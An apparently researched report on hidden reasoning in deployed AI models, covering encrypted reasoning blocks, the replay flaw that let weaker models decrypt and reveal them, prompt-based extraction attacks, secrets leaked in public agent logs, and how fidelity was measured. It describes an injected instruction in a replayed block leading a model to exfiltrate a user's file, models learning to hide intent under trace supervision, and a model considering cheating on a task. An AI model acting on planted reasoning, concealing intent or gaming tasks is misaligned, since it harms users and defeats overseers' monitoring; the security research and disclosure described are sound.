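# Hidden reasoning in deployed AI models and how concealed information leaks from it

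## What deployed models conceal, and from whom

Hidden reasoning is text that an AI model writes while working on a problem and that the company running the model does not show users in its original form. OpenAI began hiding reasoning in September 2024 with its o1 model, and by late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so. A commercial model also usually works under instructions that its users never see, and filters can block part of its output before it reaches them.

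The withheld text still has effects that outsiders can observe. It shapes the answer, it takes time to generate, and the customer pays for it. Researchers have tried to measure how much outsiders can learn from those effects, and which outsiders can learn it.

### Some terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the model's context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the model's own reasoning. The context is a single sequence with no protected section. The model can therefore use text that the provider hides from the user just as it uses any other text, and it may repeat that text if something goes wrong.

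The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Its direct customers are often developers, who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The people who use that software may never deal with the provider.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how Claude uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop whatever fails. The extra writing helps most with mathematics, programming and long tasks.

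A system prompt is a set of instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's messages. Users often cannot see these instructions, which may set the tone of a customer-service assistant or forbid certain subjects. An output filter is a separate check that can block or cut short what the model writes.

Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its provider trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey them.

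Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the reasoning as well as the answer. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used traces to teach smaller models to reason.

### One request, from question to bill

An imaginary company sells a programming assistant built on a commercial model. A user asks the assistant for a short script that swaps the rows and columns of a table.

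The company's software puts its system prompt, which the user cannot see, in front of the question and sends both to the provider. The model may therefore receive several pages when the user typed only one sentence. The provider can also add text. In mid-2025, Anthropic told developers that switching on reasoning also inserted a specialized system prompt, so the model received instructions that even the developer had not written.

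The model then reasons for anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI. The developer doesn't receive this reasoning as readable text, but can usually get a reasoning summary, which is usually written by a second model. Anthropic says that its summarizer is a different model from the one the customer chose, and that the reasoning model never receives the summary.

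The developer's software may also receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace, which it sends back with the next request. Google says it uses these copies because its API treats each request independently, so the model would otherwise lose its earlier thinking between turns.

Filters can act on a model's answer or on its reasoning. OpenAI's API can cut off an answer partway and give the content filter as the reason. Anthropic also screens the reasoning. When its safety systems flag part of a trace, the API returns that part as an encrypted block. The model can still use it, so reasoning that the reader never sees can influence the answer.

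Finally, hidden reasoning appears on the customer's bill. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a June 2026 version of its developer guide, contains a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning. The customer can therefore read at most 162 tokens, and about 86% of the output in this example is invisible. Reasoning takes up a smaller share of the sample record in Google's *Gemini thinking*, which lists 297 tokens of thought and 171 of answer for a small logic puzzle.

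All three providers charge for the full reasoning, however much of it they show. Because they charge by the token, they can hardly avoid revealing roughly how long the hidden reasoning was. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens separately. Anthropic warns customers that the billed total will not match the text they can see, and the size of the difference gives some indication of how much reasoning was hidden.

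Anyone waiting for an answer can measure how long it takes, even if the provider doesn't report it. Google gives developers a console that shows the number of thinking tokens and the delay for each request.

The person at the keyboard and the developer behind the application see rather different things:

| Material | Person using the application | Developer paying for the API |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | Usually withheld | Visible, since the developer wrote it |
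| Full reasoning | Withheld | Withheld, apart from an unreadable copy |
| Reasoning summary | Only if the application displays it | Usually available on request |
| Text stopped by a filter | Withheld | Withheld, often with a notice that a filter acted |
| Reasoning-token count | Rarely shown | Reported, or roughly deducible from the bill |
| Elapsed time | Measurable | Measurable |

### How reasoning came to be hidden

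Before o1, models mostly wrote out their reasoning because a prompt led them to. Researchers showed in 2022 that such prompts improved models' performance on arithmetic and logic problems, and the steps appeared in the answer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make o1 reason at length without such prompts.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning traces from users when it released the model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), showed traces for several sample problems, but for their own problems users saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and said it was trying to partly make up for them by teaching the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

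Other developers show their models' reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and showed its traces in full. DeepSeek could not have hidden the traces from people who run the model on their own machines.

Models of this kind have since become useful test subjects. Lu and colleagues ran their extraction experiments on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, because they could record the internal trace and compare it with the output. They did not test closed commercial models, citing the providers' restrictions on extracting outputs and on training competing models with them. They therefore had to simulate the hiding by telling the model to protect its reasoning and assuming that an interface would remove the trace. Whether their numbers hold for commercial systems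 can only be inferred.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning to API customers. With the Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic switched to summaries, which it said kept the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". The first few lines of each summary stayed more detailed to help people adjust their prompts, and the rare customer who needed the full trace could ask the sales team. The use of encryption also changed. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, which resells Claude, the older model has special blocks for redacted passages, while for the Claude 4 models the whole trace is sent in encrypted form.

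By late November 2026, even the summary was no longer standard. Anthropic's documentation lists fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, for which the API returns an empty reasoning field unless the customer asks for a summary. No setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic gives speed as the main benefit of the empty field, because the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server does not send thinking text first.

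Anthropic is stricter about other ways of getting the same text. On six of its recent models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

OpenAI's policy at the same date, in documentation that covers GPT-6.2, is similar. The company does not expose raw reasoning. Developers get a summary only if they opt in, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization's identity. The response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. The API also discards earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to a different organization or user, which OpenAI describes as one of its safeguards against distillation.

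Google's Gemini API, as documented in September 2026, returns only the final output by default, with summaries of the reasoning available on request. Google's cloud documentation is inconsistent about what developers can see. *Thinking*, in a November 2026 version that covers Gemini 4 Argon, says that developers can view "the full thinking process" in the Agent Studio console, but later describes the console's panel as showing summarized reasoning steps. The second description is probably the accurate one, because the rest of the guide explains how to get summaries but no other form of reasoning.

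Summaries can still give much more than the answer. Google's sample summary for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 describes three ways of reaching x = −2 (factoring, the quadratic formula and completing the square), then a check by substitution. OpenAI's sample has less substance, but it still gives a full paragraph of summary for the six-word answer that the capital of France is Paris.

The providers have given several reasons for hiding their models' reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor its models. OpenAI argued that a trace is useful for spotting bad behavior, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, only if the model writes it freely. It therefore did not want to train the trace to comply with its policies or to please readers, and it did not want to show users the untrained text.

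OpenAI researchers have since reported that models under strong direct supervision of their traces can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring the trace can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's stated reason for concealing reasoning is to prevent misuse. All three companies are concerned about distillation, and Lu and colleagues cite reports from each of them about attempts to copy their models this way.

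### Three adversaries

Each of these measures hides information from a particular adversary and may not stop a different one. Three adversaries matter for research on leaks.

The probing customer has an account with the provider or uses someone else's application, and can send any prompt and then send it again in a different form. Lu and colleagues assume that this adversary can only choose prompts and read the text that comes back, without access to the hidden trace, the system prompt, the weights or the training data. A real API customer often also receives summaries, token counts and encrypted blocks.

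The probing customer may want reasoning to train a rival model on, the system prompt of a competitor's product, or an answer that a filter would have blocked, and uses jailbreaks to get it. Prompt injection lets an outsider influence the model in a similar way, by placing text in its context, but during another person's session.

The log holder has a record of someone else's conversation. Developers save these logs to debug their software, and the logs can include encrypted reasoning blocks. Outsiders get logs through break-ins, or because the owners share them with a contractor or post them publicly when asking for help. An owner who removes names and passwords from the readable parts may leave the encrypted blocks in because they look like noise.

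This adversary cannot choose the questions, because someone else has already asked them. The adversary stands to gain mostly private information, such as the contents of a file that the model considered in its reasoning but left out of the answer. How well an encrypted block protects that information depends on the encryption and on the checks a provider makes when someone sends the block back.

The eavesdropper watches the connection between a customer and the provider. They might be on the same wireless network, or work for an internet company along the route or a government agency that monitors traffic. Ordinary web encryption hides the words but not the timing or approximate size of each data packet. Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the packets' sizes and timings partly depend on the text.

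Security researchers call this a side channel, which is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its length or duration, that carries information about its content. The eavesdropper cannot question the model or see the token count on the bill, and so usually learns less than the other two adversaries, such as the topic of a conversation but not its wording. But the eavesdropper needs no account or leaked file, and someone who only listens leaves nothing in the provider's records.

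## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the replay flaw

A provider that hides a model's reasoning still has to store it, because the model may need it again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have usually left it with the customer, in encrypted blocks that travel back and forth with each request. In 2026 researchers showed that the encryption kept customers from reading or altering a block, but nothing stopped them from moving it to a different conversation, where a model might reveal its contents.

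### Why the customer stores the reasoning

Anthropic uses a question about the weather in Paris to show how one answer can take several requests. The model reasons about the question, outputs a call to a weather service, and stops. The developer's software calls the service and sends the result, 20°C and sunny, to the model in a new request. The server may have kept nothing from the first request, so unless the software also sends back the earlier reasoning, the model has access to its call for the temperature but not to the reasoning behind it.

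A programming agent may call tools dozens of times before it finishes, and it may need its earlier reasoning to keep track of its plan, the explanations it has ruled out and why it opened a particular file. Anthropic therefore requires developers to return reasoning blocks complete and unmodified along with tool results. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, developers who aren't using tools can leave out the blocks from earlier turns.

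The provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer a reference number. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, point out that the customer would then have nothing to replay, but that this would require more storage and a more complicated API. It would also be awkward for customers who want the provider to retain none of their data. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, lists zero-retention services among the cases where the customer's software has to carry the whole conversation, including the hidden reasoning.

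Encryption prevents customers from reading the model's reasoning or forging it. A model treats the text in a reasoning block as its own earlier thinking, so a customer who could forge a block could insert a conclusion the model never reached, such as that a forbidden request was harmless. AWS says the encrypted field is used to verify that Claude generated the block. If the customer received a block with its readable part empty and sends it back, Anthropic's server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy and ignores any text the customer has added to the readable part.

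### What the encryption checks

As of July 2026 no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption, so outsiders inferred it from the blocks' behavior. Green noticed that the blocks grew and shrank with the amount of thinking, and that the server returned an error if he changed any of the encrypted data. Both observations fit authenticated encryption. Panfilov and colleagues describe the design as authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), a standard cryptographic tool.

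An AEAD scheme uses a secret key K, which in this case only the provider holds. To seal a piece of reasoning P, the server picks a nonce N, a number it should use only once with that key. It can also include associated data A, which doesn't have to be secret but must not change, such as a version number. The scheme produces a ciphertext C and a short authentication tag T:

Encrypt(K, N, A, P) → (C, T)

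When the block comes back, the server runs the process in reverse:

Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) → P, or an error

The ciphertext hides P from anyone without the key, but reveals its approximate length. The tag depends on the key and on all the other values. A customer who changes one character of the ciphertext would need a new tag, which nobody can compute without the key. The server therefore detects the change and returns an error.

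Suppose a customer saves a block on Monday and sends it back on Friday in an unrelated conversation. N, A, C and T have not changed, so the server does the same calculation and recovers the same P. The tag still proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it. Security researchers call this a replay, which means sending back a genuine, unaltered message in a context other than the one that produced it.

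Associated data can stop replays. Suppose the server includes the customer's account and the conversation in A when it seals the block. When the block returns, the server recomputes A from the current request instead of trusting a value supplied by the customer. The block opens in Monday's conversation because the two values match, but decryption fails in Friday's because they differ, even though the block is intact. This is called context binding. The blocks that Panfilov and colleagues studied lacked it, because the tag covered the content of the reasoning but not its context.

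The providers may have had good reasons for letting a block open anywhere. Customers cut old turns to shorten long conversations, branch a conversation from the same point, and switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task. Providers also sometimes reroute requests from one model to another. A block that opens anywhere keeps working after these changes, but one that depends on the full text of its conversation fails as soon as someone edits an earlier message. Panfilov and colleagues infer that most providers chose broad compatibility because it was simpler.

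### Green's replays

Green came across the blocks in May 2026, when an error message about a "signature" appeared while he was setting up a software agent. He spent a weekend testing the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both rejected blocks he had altered but accepted unaltered old ones with no visible error, even when he sent them out of order, in a different session or from a different account. One company's API also let him move blocks between models.

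He inferred that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers' reasoning, since a block from one account should not open for another if every account had its own key. Panfilov and colleagues later inferred the same from their own experiments. The evidence is good but indirect. A server could instead hold many keys and pick the right one from a label on the block. If it never checked which account sent the block, it would look the same from outside and have the same replay flaw.

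A single key would still matter for customers who choose zero retention. They presumably want to depend on the provider's safekeeping as little as possible, yet the secrecy of their reasoning would rest on one rarely changed key that protects everyone else's too. Sharing a key also makes a repeated nonce more likely, because the risk grows with the number of blocks encrypted under that key. Using the same nonce twice with one key can seriously weaken this kind of encryption. Green thought that the 12-byte nonces he saw were probably a bit too short.

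The server's acceptance of a block did not prove that the model had read it, because the software might have decrypted the text and then discarded it. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect, but a few changed the model's output. In one case, a model reasoned about a Social Security number. Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, and the model produced the same number unprompted.

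He could not turn this into a dependable way of reading blocks. When he told a model to think about a secret but keep it out of the answer, it mostly obeyed, even after he had moved the block to a new session. Green remained convinced that someone could get such secrets out, admitted that he couldn't prove it, and said he was publishing partly so that someone else would try. He also warned developers of chat applications to make sure that users could not slip reasoning blocks of their own into a conversation. (A separate experiment, on whether the length and duration of reasoning can give secrets away, needed no replay at all.)

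Green reported his results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. OpenAI told him that his report was not reproducible, and he sent his scripts too late to change that assessment. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but might warn developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed Anthropic's response to the providers in general, although in Green's account only Anthropic gave it.

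Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", except that it relied on application developers to be careful. He still thought both companies should fix the problem before it caused harm. Anthropic's judgment was defensible given his evidence. In his clearest case, a model revealed one number, and models mostly did not reveal what he told them to keep secret. But the secrecy of a replayed block still depended on whether the model that received it would reveal its contents, and each provider runs many models.

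### Reading a block through a weaker model

Panfilov and colleagues tested the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026. They found that blocks worked in other sessions and for other users, and that most also worked in other models from the same provider. However, one of the newest models produced blocks that no other model could read, and some older models could not read blocks from newer ones.

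The attack relied on differences in protection between a provider's models. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and add filters that look for such requests or for reasoning in the output. Their smaller models, designed for speed and low cost, often had weaker protection. The researchers took an encrypted block from a strong model, sent it unaltered to a weaker model from the same provider, and got the weaker model to write out the contents.

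The provider's own server decrypted the block, as designed, and put the text into the weaker model's context, so the attacker didn't have to break the encryption or obtain a key. Cryptographers call a system that decrypts messages on an attacker's behalf a decryption oracle. The attacker needed only an ordinary API account, an intact block and a compatible model that would comply with the extraction request. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider that monitored only its strong models for extraction attempts would have missed the attack.

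The researchers had to show that the weaker model was copying the hidden reasoning and not making up something plausible. They had no original to compare the extracted text with, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, and recorded how many reasoning tokens the provider reported. They then fed the extracted text back to the model that had produced the reasoning to get the provider's token count for it.

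The two numbers were usually very close. In a web summary of the work, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of extracted to billed length was 1.00 for all three providers, and that between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the billed length. The extracted text was also about five times as long as the summary that providers show. (In some cases the summary was misleading as well as short.)

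Matching lengths are good evidence of fidelity, meaning how closely an extracted trace matches what the model produced, but they are not proof. A model could in principle write a different text of the same length, though it is hard to see how it would do so on most of the problems. The experiment also limited generation to 12,000 tokens, so it gives little evidence about very long traces. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token without the originals.

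Another kind of evidence came from a benchmark in which agents do chores on the web for an invented person. The researchers knew this person's details in advance, and they recovered the name, street address and email address from the reasoning blocks of two different models. A model that was making things up would have been unlikely to produce them.

The flaw offered a cheap way to collect reasoning traces for distillation. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720 at list prices. An attacker who collected blocks from other people's published logs would not have had to pay for the original reasoning.

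The researchers also used the traces to look for signs that someone had already trained a model on hidden reasoning. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the first 1% of a Claude trace as the start of its own reasoning, and let it write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. They measured how many short word sequences its answer shared with Claude's answer to the same question. They did this for 30 difficult exam questions and kept the closest match from each batch of attempts.

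When the researchers gave Kimi K3 a few words of Claude's reasoning, its answers became more like Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions. The average overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. The same treatment barely affected Inkling, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 also didn't move significantly closer to Inkling's answers when the researchers gave it the opening of an Inkling trace. Claude's reasoning therefore seems to have an unusual effect on Kimi K3.

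This does not show that Moonshot trained on stolen reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. They had few questions, they ran the analysis after the providers had fixed the flaw, and their extracted traces might have contained errors. A model could also pick up some of Claude's habits from the large amount of Claude's writing posted online. Repeating the test on models with published training data would be more informative.

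Replay also made other kinds of misuse possible. In one demonstration, a model gave a harmless answer, but its decoded reasoning contained harmful details. In another, the researchers planted an instruction inside a block and replayed the block in an unrelated session. The model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the user's file to an attacker's server.

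### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions so others can check the results or continue the work. Many of these records still contain the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. About three quarters of the blocks came from GPT models and the rest from Claude models. The researchers also searched for Gemini sessions, but their breakdown of the decoded blocks includes none, so the scan does not measure how much Google's customers were exposing.

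There was too much text to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model to look for sensitive material. The first pass flagged far too much, including dummy passwords and the names of settings with no value attached. A second pass tried to separate real secrets from these false alarms. It found that 1,028 blocks, or 0.3% of the total, contained at least one real secret. Sessions averaged 47 blocks each, so the share of sessions with a leak was much higher, at 4.9% (328 sessions).

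Both percentages are rough. The first pass flagged 27,165 blocks, but the second pass judged only 6,950 of them. If the remaining blocks contained genuine items at the same rate, the total would be about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%, but the judged blocks may not have been typical. Other features of the method push the numbers up. The second pass had instructions to count doubtful cases as real, and to count a well-formed password or key even if it no longer worked. The figures also seem to include benchmark sessions, in which some of the personal details belonged to fictional people.

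Benchmark sessions also inflate the paper's headline figures of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. The researchers give a second breakdown that leaves these sessions out, and it is a better guide to what real users were exposing. It contains 704 distinct items:

| Kind of item | Found in real users' reasoning | Absent from the visible session |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, such as names and addresses | 204 | 13 |
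| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | 126 | 16 |
| Technical details, such as file paths and web addresses | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

Half of the items are technical details, and 279 of those are file or repository paths, which are usually not very sensitive. The credentials are more serious and include 33 passwords and 62 API keys, which can let a stranger use a service at the owner's expense.

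The encrypted blocks' contribution to the leak is debatable. Only 64 of the 704 items, about 9%, were missing from the readable part of the session. Anyone who downloaded the logs could have found the other 640 without decoding anything, so most of the damage came from careless publishing, although the 64 included 11 API keys.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that the total of 62 API keys matters more than the 9%. All 62 would still have been in the blocks if every user had carefully removed every secret from the readable text. The total is the better guide to the risk because the 9% depends on how careful these particular users were, and most of them evidently weren't.

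The 640 matches are also evidence that the extraction was accurate. According to the researchers, the weaker model received a block without the rest of the session, yet it produced keys and names that matched the session's readable text. The other 64 items have no such confirmation, and some may be copying errors. If the weaker model got one character of a key wrong, the result would match nothing in the visible text and would look like a secret that existed only in the reasoning.

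The researchers suggest two ways in which real secrets could end up in the hidden reasoning but not in the readable text. The model may have recalled them from earlier conversations, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text before publishing. Requests to clean up a session also exposed secrets. When a user asked an agent to remove private details, the model went back through the conversation and listed those details in its hidden reasoning, so the log the user then published contained a new copy of them.

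Users had no good way to prevent this. A tool that searches logs for passwords can't recognize one inside an encrypted block. Users also can't cut out just the sensitive part, because nobody can locate it without the key and any cut would make the tag fail. The only safe option is to delete the whole block, but then nobody can resume the session with the model's earlier reasoning intact. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page from later in 2026, acknowledges that these blocks can contain private information that users can't see when they inspect a transcript.

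Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because people are less guarded about what they give an agent at work. This is plausible, but they scanned only public logs.

The logs also let outsiders see how commercial models reason in ordinary use, which is rarely possible. Some GPT traces were in a clipped, repetitive shorthand that was hard to follow. The researchers searched for the word "cheat" and found several cases in which a model seemed to consider cheating. In one, a model asked to factor 15 with a simulated quantum circuit considered returning 3 and 5 whatever the circuit produced. It then decided to use the circuit's results and return 3 and 5 only if they failed.

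### Disclosure and repair

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the providers before publishing, and also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers wrote that by August 2026 the providers' changes had made their main extraction results impossible to reproduce. On August 11, Green added a note to his post saying that other researchers had turned his idea into "a real working attack".

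The providers had responded very differently in May. The flaw was largely the same, but Green had shown that blocks could be reused outside their original context, while Panfilov and colleagues had shown that strangers could read them in bulk. According to their web summary, the providers mostly fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by including session information so that a block works only in its own conversation and with its own model.

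The fix came too late for logs that people had already copied. Deleting a log from a website does not remove copies elsewhere, and a provider can protect those copies only by refusing to open the old blocks. The researchers therefore advise anyone who has shared a log with its blocks to treat any secrets in them as exposed, which means changing passwords and replacing keys.

Other ways to move reasoning traces between models may also remain. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that a separate flaw, in OpenAI's process for condensing long conversations, had let researchers do this.

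Even perfect context binding would not hide the reasoning from the model that continues the conversation, which must receive its earlier reasoning as ordinary text to use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". Context binding can keep a block away from a weaker model or a stranger's account, but within the original conversation the reasoning stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it or the provider's filters catch the repetition.

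## Getting a model to repeat its own reasoning

A model must read its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so an attacker can try to get the same model to write it out. In 2026, three groups of researchers tried to make models reveal their reasoning to customers without replaying encrypted blocks in a weaker model.

In an ordinary chat, providers usually drop the reasoning from earlier turns, so a model asked how it reached its last answer may no longer have that reasoning and can only explain the answer afresh. During tool use, the reasoning stays in the context until the model finishes its turn, which leaves more opportunity to make the model repeat it. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases on three open models. A plain request in the following turn never produced a near-verbatim copy of the reasoning. An attack during tool use often did, but its success rate fell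 to zero when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the context after the first tool call.

In June 2026 Lu and colleagues published Reasoning Exposure Prompting, which gives the model worked examples that include the reasoning in the visible answer. It relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern and never asks for the hidden reasoning. In August Qu and colleagues published an attack that takes several rounds within one task and uses the reasoning-token count and the reasoning summary to judge how complete each attempt is.

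In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026), Luo, Ren and colleagues turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to its lowest level and had them do their working in a part of the output that customers can read. This left little or no hidden reasoning for the visible text to copy, so the main question is whether that text resembles the models' normal reasoning.

All three groups had to deal with language models being very good at inventing reasoning. A model that no longer has its reasoning trace, or does not reveal it, can still produce a fluent account of how it might have solved the problem, including false starts and corrections.

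### Which trace is the original?

Asking a model for its reasoning can change the reasoning, so Lu and colleagues recorded three texts for each question they gave their open-weight models: the trace the model writes normally, the internal trace it writes when the prompt contains their examples, and the text it then shows the user.

The researchers compared the texts with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. When they simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the visible text scored 0.141 against the internal trace from the same session. With the examples, it scored 0.618. The visible text's overlap with the model's normal trace rose less, from 0.169 to 0.322.

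The second figure looks low partly because a model words its reasoning differently each time. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary traces that the same model wrote in separate runs on the same mathematics problem, and found average ROUGE-L scores of about 0.20 for both open models they tested. The two studies used different models and questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Since a question has no single true trace, an extracted trace can only be faithful to one particular run.

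This affects how to read the results for the other models that Lu and colleagues tested. Their label "essentially immune" does not fit Qwen3.6-27B. They based it on the low score of the model's visible text against its normal trace, 0.158, but the same text scored 0.621 against the internal trace from that session, about as high as for the models they consider vulnerable. The examples seem to have changed how the model reasoned, and it then copied out much of the changed reasoning. Two of the six models resisted copying better, scoring 0.188 and 0.255 against the internal traces from their own sessions.

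Two defenses that worked through the prompt had a limited and inconsistent effect. Another, based on training models to resist injected instructions, cut the overlap between visible text and internal trace by 68% in one model and 75% in another. It also did some damage, lowering the share of final answers that matched from about a third to between 13% and 17%. The researchers describe these defenses as stand-ins that shouldn't be taken for the ones providers use.

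A trace's usefulness for distillation is weak evidence that it is genuine, because their own results suggest that a reconstruction can work as well as the original. A small model trained on the exposed traces from Qwen3-14B scored 72.4% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 70.3% for one trained on the genuine internal traces. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, training on traces that another model had reconstructed afterwards gave a score of 20.0%, compared with 13.3% for the genuine traces. These differences are small, and the second amounts to two problems out of 30.

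### Measuring length and wording

For commercial models, the simplest check is again to compare the extracted text with the reported reasoning-token count. The difference can be expressed as a length error:

length error = | extracted length / reported length − 1 |

In the best-known example, Qu and colleagues extracted 33,463 tokens from a commercial model whose reported reasoning length was 32,948 tokens. The extracted text was 515 tokens, or about 1.6%, longer than the reported length.

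This is impressive for such a long text, but a similar token count doesn't show that the tokens are the same. A model could copy the first half of its reasoning and pad the rest to about the right length.

The counts also came from different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The provider counted the original with its own tokenizer, and the researchers had to count the extracted text with a public one. The counts could therefore differ for a perfect copy or match for a flawed one. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their replay experiments by using the provider's count for both texts.

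A more serious problem is that the attack makes several attempts at each trace and keeps the one closest to the reported length. This selection produces some of the agreement in length.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used length to decide which extracted traces to trust. For one model, the researchers accepted a trace if its token count was within 1% or three tokens of the reported count, whichever was larger. For another, whose provider rounded its counts to multiples of 64 as of September 2026, they allowed a difference of one 64-token step. More than 99% of the traces passed. The first test is strict, but the second is a weak check on short traces, since 64 tokens is 16% of a 400-token trace.

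When the original reasoning is available, researchers can compare the wording directly. Qu and colleagues use exact token match, the share of the original's tokens that reappear in the extracted text in exactly matching stretches, with extra or missing text allowed between them. This measure can also mislead on its own, because a very long text that contained the whole original would score 100%.

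They therefore count an extraction as near-verbatim only if its length error is at most 10% and its exact token match is at least 90%. Suppose the original has 1,000 tokens, and the extracted text has 1,050 and reproduces 920 of the original's tokens exactly. The length error is 5% and the match is 92%, so it passes. A text of the same length that reproduced only 700 would fail.

### Results on open models

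The researchers ran their main test on 360 questions in mathematics, science, programming and common-sense reasoning, using three models whose traces are public. They hid the traces from the attack and used them only for scoring.

| Model | Near-verbatim (90% match, length within 10%) | Stricter test (99% match, length within 1%) | Average exact match | Average exact match of an invented trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
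| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 46.1% | 0.823 | 0.160 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 31.1% | 0.649 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 22.8% | 0.495 | 0.093 |

The last column is the most useful comparison. It covers traces that a separate model made up from the question, the answer and a summary of the reasoning. None of them passed the near-verbatim test. An exact match of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore well above what a good guess achieves, and the attack was clearly recovering text that the target model still had in its context.

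Reasoning Exposure Prompting did little better than guessing on this test, with near-verbatim rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' results, because a text can share a good deal of wording with the original and still fall far short of a 90% exact match. Lu and colleagues also tested different models.

Some of the successful copies were very long. DeepSeek's model used 21,106 tokens on a physics question, and the attack returned a copy of 21,109. It differed in only three of 1,132 lines, and only in how mathematical symbols were written. But longer traces were generally harder to copy. The success rate on this model was 59% to 86% for traces of up to 16,000 tokens, depending on their length, and 32% for longer ones.

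When the attack failed, it was usually because the extracted text was too short. The researchers found no refusals among these cases, so the models had complied but given a condensed version of their reasoning. The researchers ran each question only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The failures also show how well length works as a test of fidelity. Across this test and three others, 470 of the texts extracted from DeepSeek's model were within 10% of the right length, and 454 of those (97%) also passed the wording check. The rate was 92% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for Qwen3.5-Plus. A close length is therefore good evidence of fidelity for some models, but Qwen3.5-Plus substantially reworded more than one in five texts of about the right length. Nobody can calculate this rate for a commercial model without its traces, and models trained to protect their reasoning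 might reword it more often.

### Indirect evidence from commercial models

Qu and colleagues then tested five commercial models from Google and Anthropic on 400 questions each. Depending on the model, 9.5% to 36.5% of the extracted texts were within 10% of the reported length, and 16.5% to 67.5% were off by more than 30%. The 33,463-token trace was therefore unusually good, and it came from a separate run that allowed longer reasoning. The researchers reported their findings to both companies and to OpenAI.

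For two of the models, about two thirds of the texts had a length error between 10% and 30%. The texts extracted from these two models also agreed best with the provider's summaries. The public tokenizer may have counted fewer tokens than the provider's would have, in which case many of these texts could be better copies than their lengths suggest.

The researchers also checked the extracted texts against the summaries, using only texts that had a summary and were within 30% of the reported length. A language model split each summary into separate claims and looked for support for them in the extracted text. On average, it found support for between 85% and 99% of the claims. But a model that solved the problem again from scratch would probably make many of the same claims, so this is better evidence that the text is about the right solution than that it is a copy of the original reasoning.

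Shared vocabulary is a slightly more demanding test. On average, the extracted texts contained between 44% and 84% of the tokens in the summary. The researchers checked this measure on open models and found that it correlated at 0.53 with real overlap, where 1 would be perfect, so it is only a moderate guide. The attack also used the reported length to improve itself, and for four of the five models it used the summary too, so neither is a fully independent check on the result.

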